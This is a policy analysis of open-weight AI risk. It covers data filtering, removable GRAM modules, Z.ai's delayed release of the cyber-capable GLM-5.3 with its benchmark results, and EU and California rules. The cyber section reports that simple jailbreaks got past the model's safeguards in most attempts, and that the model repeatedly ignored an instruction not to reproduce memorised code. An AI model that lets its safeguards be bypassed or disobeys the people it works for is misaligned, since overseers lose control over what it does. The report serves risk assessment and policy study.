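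Chemical weapons look more like a narrow topic than a whole field. A developer could remove documents about nerve agents, but the model would still learn how reactions work, why some pesticides are poisonous and how factories handle dangerous substances, and it might infer some of the missing information from this. Casper and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem for filtering, citing research in which models drew surprisingly general conclusions from scattered information. Removing enough chemistry to prevent this would cause the same loss of useful knowledge that led Li and colleagues to leave chemistry out of their unlearning experiment.

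There is also little direct evidence on how well filtering works for chemical weapons. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic researchers found filtering highly effective at removing harmful information about CBRN weapons. But that result covers CBRN weapons as a group, so it may be weak evidence about chemical weapons in particular.

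Filtering is harder still for cyber because the dangerous ability is mostly a skill. Finding a flaw in a program requires understanding what it does, noticing where it could go wrong and testing the idea. Programmers do the same when they fix their own mistakes. A developer could filter out hacking manuals and collections of known exploits, but a model trained on millions of ordinary programs would still have most of what it needed. Filtering out the programs as well would leave a model that could not write code, which is one of the main things customers pay for.

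Casper and colleagues call it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities as closely connected as cyber attack and defence. For now, a developer worried about an open-weight model's cyber skills cannot expect much help from filtering.

### Modules that a developer can remove

Filtering also forces a developer to choose one set of abilities for everyone. A vaccine laboratory may need the virology that an ordinary user does not, and training a separate model for each type of customer would be extremely expensive. Roland and colleagues, who work mainly at the company AE Studio and at Anthropic, propose a way to get several versions from one training run. They call it gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM:

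1. Label the training text as general or as belonging to a sensitive subject. In the main experiment, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language that stood in for specialised code.
2. Give each layer of the model a small extra module for each subject.
3. When the model reads virology text, always adjust the virology module, but adjust the shared part of the model only about half the time. The module then absorbs most of the subject.
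4. When the model reads general text, adjust the shared part. Occasionally switch on one of the modules as well, so that the shared part learns to work with or without it.
5. After training, delete the modules that a particular group of users should not have.

An early test used children's stories on 48 topics. For each topic, Roland and colleagues found the point in an ordinary model's training at which it performed as well as the GRAM model. With its module for alien encounters in place, the GRAM model performed as well on that topic as the ordinary model did 99% of the way through training. With its module for deadlines removed, its performance on deadline stories matched the ordinary model's at 61%. A model that had never been trained on deadline stories still reached 65%, because most of the language in one children's story also appears in others.

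The results with scientific text were similar. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and one training run produced five versions of a model with about a fifth of the computing needed to train five filtered models.

GRAM did better than filtering when the labels were incomplete. With only half the text labelled, the filtered models still performed as well on the subjects they were supposed to lack as the ordinary model would with 85% of its training, compared with 60% for GRAM. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has specialised in virology, unlabelled virology text mostly changes that module too. This could be a significant advantage, because no real filter catches everything.

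An open-weight developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights and offer the complete model to vetted users on its own servers. Training the model to refuse would instead leave those modules in the published weights.

It is less certain that the ability would stay missing. Roland and colleagues retrained their models on about half a million tokens for each subject, roughly 1/600 of what *Deep Ignorance* used, and they expect a better-equipped attacker could recover part of what was missing. They also measured how well the models predicted text, before the training that turns a model into a useful assistant.

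Their cybersecurity result needs particular caution because the module learned from academic papers on the subject, while ordinary programming stayed in the shared part of the model. Removing the module showed that GRAM can separate knowledge of those papers, but not that it can separate the skill of breaking into a computer from the skill of writing software. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that no method may be able to cleanly separate two abilities that overlap this much.

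### Checking whether a filter worked

A developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long and expensive training run, and fixing the problem could mean restarting the run. Casper and colleagues add that the internet contains text in many languages. A filter built from English papers, like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, could easily miss the same facts in Russian or Chinese. Larger models learn more from each document, and nobody knows whether they will need stricter filters.

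Outsiders can rarely help because companies disclose so little. *Deep Ignorance* found that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful material, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result.

The gpt-oss filter shows why those details matter. OpenAI thought attackers might gain little by restoring the missing biology, because gpt-oss already did about as well in the subject as o4-mini. Casper and colleagues cite the same experiment as a case of ineffective filtering. Both readings could be right, since an attacker has little to restore if the filter removed little that mattered.

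## Cyberattack: the delayed release of GLM-5.3

Filtering does little to limit hacking skill, so a developer whose model turns out to be good at hacking has to decide who gets the weights and when. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3, gave selected security firms access to its most sensitive abilities first, and held back the weights for about two weeks.

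### Three kinds of hacking ability

Most cyber tests of AI models measure one of three abilities. Defenders have a use for all of them.

| Ability | What an attacker gains | Defensive work that uses the same skill |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an unknown flaw in software | A way in that nobody is guarding | Programmers check their own code |
| Turning a flaw into a working attack | A tool that less skilled people can reuse | Security teams prove that a flaw is serious and decide what to fix first |
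| Running a long intrusion unaided | More victims for each skilled attacker | Hired testers rehearse an attack on a client's network |

Specialists call a flaw a zero-day when the software's maker doesn't know about it and so has had no days to repair it. Many flaws only make a program crash. Turning a flaw into an attack means making the program do what the intruder wants, which is usually much harder than making it crash. A long intrusion involves getting into one machine, moving on to others and reaching the data, with many failed attempts.

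The ability to find flaws helps defenders most, because the people who own the code can fix them, often without building an attack that uses them. Rehearsing whole intrusions is valuable too, but fairly few professionals do it, and a provider could check who they are. So defenders would lose less if managed access applied to long intrusions than if it applied to finding flaws.

### What Z.ai announced

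Z.ai unveiled GLM-5.3 on August 14. In the model card, the company wrote that cyber ability had developed "faster than we expected" as it expanded post-training, the stage after a model has learned from a huge body of text, when the developer trains it further on particular tasks. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June, so all the improvement came from post-training.

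The model's hacking ability cannot have been a surprise, though the speed of its improvement may have been. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. A rule based on a model's size, like the one in the 2023 executive order, could not have distinguished GLM-5.3 from its much weaker predecessor. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so a well-funded group could have tried to train that model to find flaws too.

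Z.ai released the model in stages. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reported that customers could use it from the start through the company's coding products and API. Only vetted security partners could use sensitive features for building attacks, and Z.ai planned to release the weights two weeks later. The weights came out slightly early, on August 25, 11 days after the announcement, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, a post on an Italian technology site.

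Z.ai delayed the release to finish safety evaluations and strengthen the model's security, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Z.ai also said it had added safeguards that would reject malicious requests but still allow legitimate defensive testing. Neither Axios nor eWeek mentions any tests for biological or chemical weapons in the review. The model card gives benchmark scores and test settings, but no findings from the review.

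Even so, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which later wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, said he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

Accounts of GLM-5.3 differ on its size and licence. The model card lists 753 billion parameters, while eWeek gives 700 billion. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that a second model, GLM-5.3 Flash, has 320 billion parameters and an MIT licence, which lets people use and change it with hardly any conditions. The main model may have a different licence.

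### The company's own scores

Z.ai reported results on three cyber benchmarks. The table compares GLM-5.3 with its predecessor and with two leading closed models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: dealing with known flaws in real software | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: progress towards a working attack | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
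| ExploitGym: attack tasks completed, of 869, in six hours | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

(The six hours are adjusted for each model's speed. eWeek attributes the Fable 5 scores to Claude Mythos 5, but the model card lists them under Fable 5.)

GLM-5.3's first place on CyberGym made many headlines, but its lead was less than a percentage point, which is too small to mean much. The ExploitBench and ExploitGym results are more informative. GLM-5.3 was only modestly better than GLM-5.2 at handling known flaws, but its ExploitBench score more than doubled and it completed more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks. The model improved most at skills that attackers need more than defenders do, although Z.ai presented the release as an "open shield" to help defenders.

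A high CyberGym score also does not show that a model can find new flaws. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an earlier post on the same site, notes that the benchmark measures something else and cites a result from the paper that introduced CyberGym. Models caused 759 crashes, of which manual review confirmed only 9 as zero-days. That is about 84 crashes to check by hand for each confirmed zero-day.

### The 2,436 flaws

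Z.ai's best evidence that its models were useful to defenders was the 2,436 flaws it said they had found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Some of the flaws were about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and half a dozen Chinese security companies as collaborators, and experts screened the findings and removed duplicates. The total therefore reflects what specialists and models achieved together, which is less than some of the coverage implies but still a great deal of useful work.

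Reports also differ on how serious the flaws were. SC Media and My Big Plunge described 1,097 of them as medium to high severity, whereas Axios described more than 1,000 as critical and high. The milder description is safer to use because it appears in more than one account.

When Z.ai announced the model, it had publicly disclosed only 53 of the flaws, about 2% of the total. It kept the details of the others private while it notified the projects, which is normal practice because publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. Most of the flaws therefore probably still had to be fixed when the two weeks began.

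Z.ai also offered to scan other people's code repositories for flaws through OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 (*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here*, 2026). A service like this does not require public weights, because the company can run the model itself.

### What independent testers found

Outside groups had already tested GLM-5.2's cyber abilities. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment on July 8 and found them similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released in February. GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, also found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws.

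Several groups have since tested GLM-5.3. In an assessment published on September 17, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The test by Japan's AI Safety Institute was the most instructive because its first result was wrong.

The institute used ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on known flaws in V8, the part of Google Chrome that runs the code in web pages. A model submits attack code, a grading tool runs it, and the model earns up to 16 points according to how much control it gained. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese newspaper article, reports that GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2. When the testers read the records, they saw that GLM-5.3 had never called the grading tool in 32 of the 41 tasks.

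They changed how their software handled the model's reasoning from one turn to the next, and ran both GLM models again:

| Model | Average score, of 16 | Tasks in which it reached the highest level of control, of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 |

The corrected score is close to the 54.4% (about 8.7 points) that Z.ai reported. CAISI got about 9.8 points, but it gave the model three attempts at each task and kept the best. Z.ai's claim about ExploitBench is therefore well supported.

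After the failed first run, a tester in a hurry could have announced that GLM-5.3 was harmless, when a few settings had caused the failure. People who download a model can try as many settings as they like. The Japanese institute concluded that a model's failure under one set of conditions does not show that it lacks the ability.

Researchers at Anthropic ran the same benchmark and counted only complete attacks. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). That difference could easily be chance. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by the same researchers, adds that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and never worked against Claude models with their safeguards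 on. Anthropic sells a closed rival and benefits from this comparison, but its counts fit the results of the Japanese and American testers, who have no product to sell.

### Longer attacks, and the problem of memory

ExploitBench covers one piece of software running by itself. A real browser has more layers of protection, so a high score does not mean a model can take over someone's computer. The best evidence on whole intrusions comes from Irregular, the security firm that also tested Beam.

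Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios in simulated networks, each with many steps that depended on earlier ones. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 10 scenarios in a separate assessment, but the tests were not identical, according to *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (The Straits Times).

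GLM-5.3 did not refuse any of the 13 tasks. Irregular used the official weights, so it tested the model as it stood after Z.ai's safety review. The model may have treated a simulated exercise as legitimate testing, which Z.ai had said it would allow. Even so, the result suggests that the added safeguards would do little to stop an attacker who describes an attack as practice.

Irregular also raised a doubt about scores for finding flaws. It planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had been helped by remembering the original code from training, which it could compare with the altered version. When told not to reproduce code from memory, the model repeatedly did so anyway, which should worry defenders who plan to let it work unsupervised.

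The Israeli company A Security built new web applications for its test, each with 14 planted flaws, so the models could not find the flaws from memory. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that GLM-5.3 found 86% of them per run, or about 12 of 14, and was the only model to find every flaw at least once in three runs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another open-weight model, found 93% per run, and five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI did no better than GLM-5.3 on average. The exact ranking means little, because one flaw is worth seven percentage points and all the models worked inside A Security's own attack system.

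Whether a model discovered a flaw or remembered it also matters less to some attackers than to testers. For testers, a remembered flaw weakens the claim that the model can discover new ones. An intruder targeting a machine that has not been updated needs only publicly known flaws, which a model can supply from memory.

### The lag in cyber

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) made its first public estimate of how far open-weight models lag in cyber capability after testing GLM-5.2. On narrow tasks, which each test a particular skill, the model performed like Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On cyber ranges, which are practice networks where a model must carry out a long attack by itself, it performed like Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, so it was about four months behind on narrow tasks and seven on cyber ranges. AISI had measured a gap of six to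 ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

Estimates for GLM-5.3 fall in the same range. The Straits Times reports a US government estimate of about four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the Epoch AI analysis behind the earlier estimate, ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index.

Irregular's results suggest that open-weight models lag further behind closed models on whole intrusions than on single steps. Irregular had first seen a similar pattern of progress in GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3. If so, attackers who use open-weight models will need a skilled person to plan and supervise for a while longer, though that person could work much faster.

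AISI warned that the shrinking gap leaves defenders less time to prepare for each new kind of attack, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The value of a few months' head start depends on how defenders use it, and Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest attempt to use one.

### Mythos Preview and restricted access

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and described it as the first AI model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself. Anthropic expected other models to catch up, so it offered Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. These defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

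Both companies gave selected partners early access. Z.ai's restriction ended when it published the weights, whereas Anthropic could keep its own in place. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people used GLM-5.3 after release. One count on the model's Hugging Face page showed about 410,000 downloads in a month, though some were probably automatic or repeated.

Restricting access puts the defenders who are left out at a disadvantage. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe complained in June that attackers could run capable AI agents in secret while most defenders could not use Mythos. (Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 a day after the US government restricted access to two of Anthropic's newer models, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*.) He predicted a black market in hosted open-weight models, like the existing markets for malicious software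 and stolen passwords.

There are some early signs that he was right to worry. GLM-5.3 is too big for an ordinary computer, since its 753 billion parameters take up about 1.5 terabytes at two bytes each, but a criminal can rent hardware or hijack someone else's. The Japanese institute cites a report that attackers had used an open-weight model in a cloud system they had broken into. Axios reports that the company Dream found attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. As far as the reports show, neither case involved GLM-5.3, and it is unclear whether the attackers would have failed without an open model.

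Saxe's complaint is a good argument for letting more defenders use closed models, but a weaker argument against limited release in general. When a Glasswing member finds a flaw in widely used software, everyone who installs the patch benefits, including people who never had access to Mythos.

### Whether open weights help defenders

The best example of an open-weight model helping a defender is still Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 break-in. According to Axios, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after closed models declined the work.

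The episode is weaker support for publishing the weights of stronger models. Hugging Face had the staff and hardware to run a huge model at short notice, which few victims of a cyberattack have. A closed provider could also have prevented the problem by approving Hugging Face's security team beforehand. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the job, and a defender who already has it gains less from the weights of GLM-5.3, whose biggest improvement was in building attacks.

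Once a programmer fixes a software flaw, attackers can no longer use it against any copy that gets the update. Releasing a powerful model could therefore leave the world safer in the long run, if defenders find and fix the flaws first. People's vulnerability to a new virus has no comparable fix, because even a good vaccine has to reach them one by one.

In an article that traeai carried in August, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned that AI models were becoming so good at finding unknown flaws and badly configured systems that organisations needed to scan their own systems with AI before someone else did. OpenAI would like them to buy its models for this, but the advice is sound whichever model they use. When a developer publishes the weights of such a model, other organisations have to do this work. A bank can hire people to scan its systems and deal with the results, but a small hospital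 or a town's water company may have nobody to do it.

Someone also has to repair the flaws that scanning finds. Volunteers maintain many open-source projects in their spare time, and they have to read each report, decide whether the flaw is real and write a repair that breaks nothing else. Then every user has to install it. In March 2017, Microsoft published a repair for a flaw in Windows. Two months later, the malicious program WannaCry used the flaw to attack computers that still lacked the repair, disrupting hospitals across England, and NotPetya used it again in June.

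Publishing a repair can help an attacker, because it reveals where the flaw was. AI makes such attacks cheaper. Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3 Flash public information about two flaws, and the model combined the flaws into a working attack. Kumari reports that this took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of the model's time, and cost $20.40. If a criminal can do the same, an organisation that takes two months to install updates is in much more danger than before.

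Some systems never get repaired. The maker of a cheap home router may stop issuing updates after a few years, or go out of business, while the router stays in use. Factories and hospitals keep old equipment running because replacing it is expensive or because an update might interrupt production or treatment. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 helped researchers find exploitable flaws in software for network devices, which people often neglect. Better tools for finding flaws in these systems help attackers almost exclusively.

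The Japanese institute suggests that security teams use results from tests like its own to help decide which flaws to fix first. Teams cannot install every update at once, so they rank flaws by severity and by whether criminals are already using them. The institute proposes also considering whether a freely available model has managed to attack the flaw. It has not yet tested whether this improves the ranking, and it warns against delaying a repair just because a model failed to attack the flaw.

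### What a two-week delay can buy

Two weeks is enough time to test a model. The Japanese institute's corrected run of GLM-5.3 took about 74 hours of running time and cost $679. Z.ai could have repeated that test several times and still had days left to study the results.

The delay seems to have done much less for the safeguards. Most of Anthropic's simple attempts to bypass them succeeded, and Irregular met no refusals. More time might have produced better safeguards, but people who have the weights can remove those too.

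How much a delay helps with repairs depends on how quickly people install them. Suppose that a repair is ready on the day of the announcement, that a tenth of the affected machines will never receive it, and that among the rest, half of those still exposed receive it every 30 days. The share of affected machines still exposed after t days is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 2^(−t/30).

| Days after the repair comes out | Machines still exposed |
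|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 14 | 75% |
| 90 | 21% |
| 120 | 16% |
| 365 | 10% |

These numbers are invented, but slow installation of updates would produce the same general pattern. After two weeks, three quarters of the machines are still open to attack. After four months, which is roughly the head start that Mythos Preview gave defenders over GLM-5.3, most are safe. Waiting much longer would protect few additional machines, because nobody will ever update the ones that remain.

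For most of the 2,436 flaws, even the 14-day figure is too optimistic, because the software makers had probably not finished fixing them. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, more than six times as long as Z.ai's delay.

A longer delay would have made a real difference only if no rival published an equally capable model in the meantime. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it was far ahead of other open-weight models. The best of them on ExploitBench in Z.ai's table was Kimi K3, which scored 32.2%, and CAISI had independently measured 32%. Withholding GLM-5.3 would therefore have kept the public from getting a considerably stronger attack tool, at least for a time. By November, however, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was doing slightly better than GLM-5.3 in A Security's test of web applications. That test is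 easier than ExploitBench and does not show that the two models are equally good at building attacks, but it suggests that Z.ai, acting alone, could have given defenders at most months of extra time.

Z.ai could have used those months better by tying the release to repairs instead of a date. It knew which projects contained the flaws and could have waited for the most widely used ones to publish fixes, then allowed users a few weeks to install them. Meanwhile, it could have kept running the model on its own servers for approved defenders and scanned code for projects that lacked the money or staff to do it themselves.

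## Rules that name the domains

Z.ai decided for itself how long to hold back GLM-5.3. In the European Union and California, developers of the most powerful models also have legal duties, and both sets of rules name biological, chemical and cyber dangers. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply with it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. A third rulebook, the voluntary framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026, is the only one of the three written specifically for open-weight models.

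### How each rulebook describes the danger

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, lists four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. The first covers "attacks or accidents", and the second covers "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems". For both, the test is whether a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious people or significantly increases the harm they could do.

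The first half of that test resembles the wording in Executive Order 14110 about help for non-experts. The second half extends the test to models that are useless to a beginner but let a skilled group do more damage, which is the main worry about biological design models.

Developers must also look for other risks, such as harm to public health or fundamental rights. The Code's examples include sexual images of real people made without their consent, the misuse for which Kapoor and colleagues found the best evidence in 2024. But such images are not among the four risks that developers must always assess.

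SB 53 is concerned only with catastrophes. A risk counts if the model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
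- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The list does not include manipulation. The cyber definition also seems to leave out attacks in which a criminal directs a model step by step. The attack that GLM-5.3 Flash built for Anthropic's researchers still took 20 minutes of a person's attention, and a court would have to decide whether that counts as meaningful supervision. The EU Code avoids this problem because its test is how much the model helps an attacker.

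SB 53 handles marginal risk well. It excludes information from a model if people can find much the same information elsewhere, but not if the only other source is another AI model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's open-weight model, to show that the information was already available. This prevents risk from rising gradually through a series of models that each look harmless compared with the last.

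The paper by Concordia AI and Z.ai (Tse and colleagues) relies on a companion document, which Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, to define the dangers and set limits. That document's "red lines" are unacceptable outcomes, and its "yellow lines" are early warnings that a developer should add safeguards. The main text names red lines for cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and loss of control, and only a footnote adds chemical risks.

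Tse and colleagues then set loss of control aside because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. That is debatable, because the developer of an open-weight model that behaves dangerously has to rely on thousands of strangers to shut down their copies. The provider of a closed model can shut down every copy itself, unless someone has stolen the weights.

### What triggers a duty

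| | EU AI Act and Code | SB 53 | Concordia AI and Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | The Act is binding, the Code is voluntary | Binding in California | Voluntary |
| Main trigger | Training with more than 10^25 operations | Training with more than 10^26 operations, with further duties for companies that have revenue above $500 million | Dangerous capabilities close to the frontier |
| Dangers besides CBRN and cyber | Loss of control, manipulation | Serious crimes by an unsupervised model, evading control | Persuasion |
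| Main duty before publishing weights | Assess the risks, reduce them to an acceptable level and report to the EU's AI Office | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Test what others could make of the model, then choose a suitable form of release |

The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it took more than 10^25 operations to train, and the European Commission can also designate a model for other reasons. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took almost four times as many operations as the EU threshold, but less than half as many as California's. Many capable open-weight models could fall between the two thresholds.

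Neither trigger measures how dangerous a model is. Further training of an existing base model made GLM-5.3 much better at building attacks, but such training may add only modestly to the total computing. Specialised biological models may fall outside both laws. Evo 2 took less computing than either threshold, and a model that works only with DNA would probably not count as general-purpose.

A capability trigger like the one Tse and colleagues use addresses the concern more directly, but a developer has to test a model to know whether the trigger applies. The amount of computing used in training is easier to measure, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. A computing threshold works reasonably well for deciding who must run tests, as long as nobody assumes that a model below it is safe.

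### Where the open-source exemption stops

The AI Act exempts some developers of open general-purpose models from two requirements, according to *Article 53* in the European Commission's online guide to the Act. These developers don't have to write technical documentation for the authorities or give information to companies that build on the model. To qualify, they must release the model under a licence that lets people freely use, change and share it, and publish the weights along with information about the model's design and use.

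The exemption makes sense because anyone can download and examine an exempt model. It does not cover copyright, so the developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training material. A developer may not qualify if its licence bans certain uses, as Meta's has banned military use.

The exemption ends once a model poses systemic risk. *Recital 104* of the Act explains that an open licence is then not "a sufficient reason to exclude compliance". The developer of such an open-weight model therefore has the same duties as OpenAI or Anthropic.

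According to Tse and colleagues, a person who significantly changes a model's capabilities or systemic risk becomes its provider under EU law, and so responsible for it. This could in principle cover a group that strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and uploads the result, but the Commission would first have to find out who they were.

### What the EU Code requires before release

For each of the four main risks, the developer defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one the model has not reached, and explains which tiers it considers acceptable. It then tests the model and adds a safety margin for mistakes, including capabilities the tests may have missed. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, or keep the model off the market.

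Several details matter especially for open weights:

- The tests must match the skill of the attackers the developer is worried about, which can mean retraining the model as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.
- Safeguards must be robust against people who try to remove them by fine-tuning, and must suit the way the developer plans to distribute the model.
- The safeguards listed as examples include filtering the training data and not publishing the weights at first.
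- After release, the developer must keep watching for misuse. It cannot see what people do with downloaded copies, but it can search public forums, code repositories and known malicious software.

If applied strictly, the second of these would let a developer release a model only after showing that it is acceptably safe without refusals.

The Code also allows a developer lighter duties for a model that is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". The reference must either have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before July 2025, and the developer must know enough about it to make the comparison. This is stricter than the comparisons in most open-weight releases, because a competitor's recent model cannot serve as the reference if nobody has assessed it. The developer may still ignore small increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk, though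 a series of them could add up.

The rules on theft require a developer to protect its weights against, among others, a team of about ten professional hackers with several months and up to €1 million. This duty ends when the developer publishes the weights, since anyone, including those hackers, can then download them. It also does not apply to a model weaker than one that is already public. Both exceptions are logical, since guarding a public file is pointless, but they make the decision to publish the one that matters.

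Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act, and signing is not conclusive proof of compliance. The European Commission reports that most of the relevant developers have signed. Meta, then the best-known Western publisher of open weights, declined to sign when the Code came out in July 2025.

### What California requires

SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. A developer of a model above the computing threshold must publish a basic report when it releases the model. If the developer also has annual revenue above $500 million, it must publish a framework explaining how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, tests models against them, reduces the risk and decides whether to release a model. Its report on each new model must also summarise the results of those tests.

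The law defines deployment to include letting other people copy or modify a model, so it covers open-weight releases, but it sets no special test for them. A company must describe how it protects unreleased weights, and it is free to decide which weights to release.

The law's most important requirement is probably that large developers follow the frameworks they publish. If a company promises not to release any model that would help beginners make a biological weapon and then releases one, it breaks the law, even though California does not ban the release itself. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is only 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. The company can avoid the penalty by weakening its framework first, though it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

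Stricter bills have been vetoed or amended. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which contained a similar ban, in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53.

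### The framework for open-weight models

Tse and colleagues concentrate on the question that the two laws leave mostly to the developer, which is how public weights should change the assessment. They ask developers to consider four things together:

1. The deployment environment is where people use the model and who oversees them. A downloaded model may end up in a hospital, a bank or a private house, under any country's laws.
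2. The threat source is whoever or whatever might cause harm. Tse and colleagues describe four levels of attacker, from ordinary users with ready-made tools to organisations with resources like the developer's own.
3. The enabling capability is what the model makes possible without extra safeguards, especially abilities that remove the main obstacle to an attack.
4. Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through screening of DNA orders or good network security.

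A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed the fourth. The same weights could therefore be acceptable in a well-protected country and unacceptable elsewhere, or become acceptable once defences improve. But openly released weights are available in every country at once, so it is unclear which country's resilience should count. For pandemic risk, it seems sensible to use the least protected country, because an outbreak there would spread.

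Tse and colleagues argue that the capability threshold should be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer of an open-weight model can no longer block attackers. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a closed model. Its provider stops 800 of them, and the model raises the success rate of the other 200 by 5 percentage points, which adds 10 successes. If the model were open-weight, all 1,000 could use it, so raising their success rate by just 1 point would also add 10 successes.

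The difference depends on how many people the closed model's provider stops. If it stopped only 200, the closed model would cause 40 additional successes, and the open model would have to raise the success rate by 4 percentage points to match it. Tse and colleagues accept that closed models have weaknesses too, and that defenders' use of open models might eventually justify a higher threshold. They give no figure for how much lower the threshold should be today.

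A developer that has already retrained the model and measured the result, as OpenAI did, should not also lower the threshold to allow for retraining, because that would count the same danger twice. The larger number of users and the lack of monitoring would still justify a lower threshold.

**Green, yellow and red.** The developer then places the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Condition | What the developer does |
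|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even if people remove the safeguards | Publishes the weights, with documentation |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with safeguards by the developer and hosting sites | Releases in stages, limits access to vetted users, or offers the model through an API while it considers publication |
| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspends or postpones release |

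A developer that discovers a model it has published belongs in the red zone cannot withdraw it, so hosting sites, defenders and governments have to deal with the risk.

The yellow zone requires tiered release, rather than leaving developers to grant access to selected partners as a favour. Özcan and colleagues had proposed a similar system in 2025, in which developers could release a model more openly if they showed it was safe. Both proposals allow options between publishing a model's weights and withholding the model entirely. Researchers can examine a model under controlled access, and a vaccine laboratory can use it, without the weights being made public.

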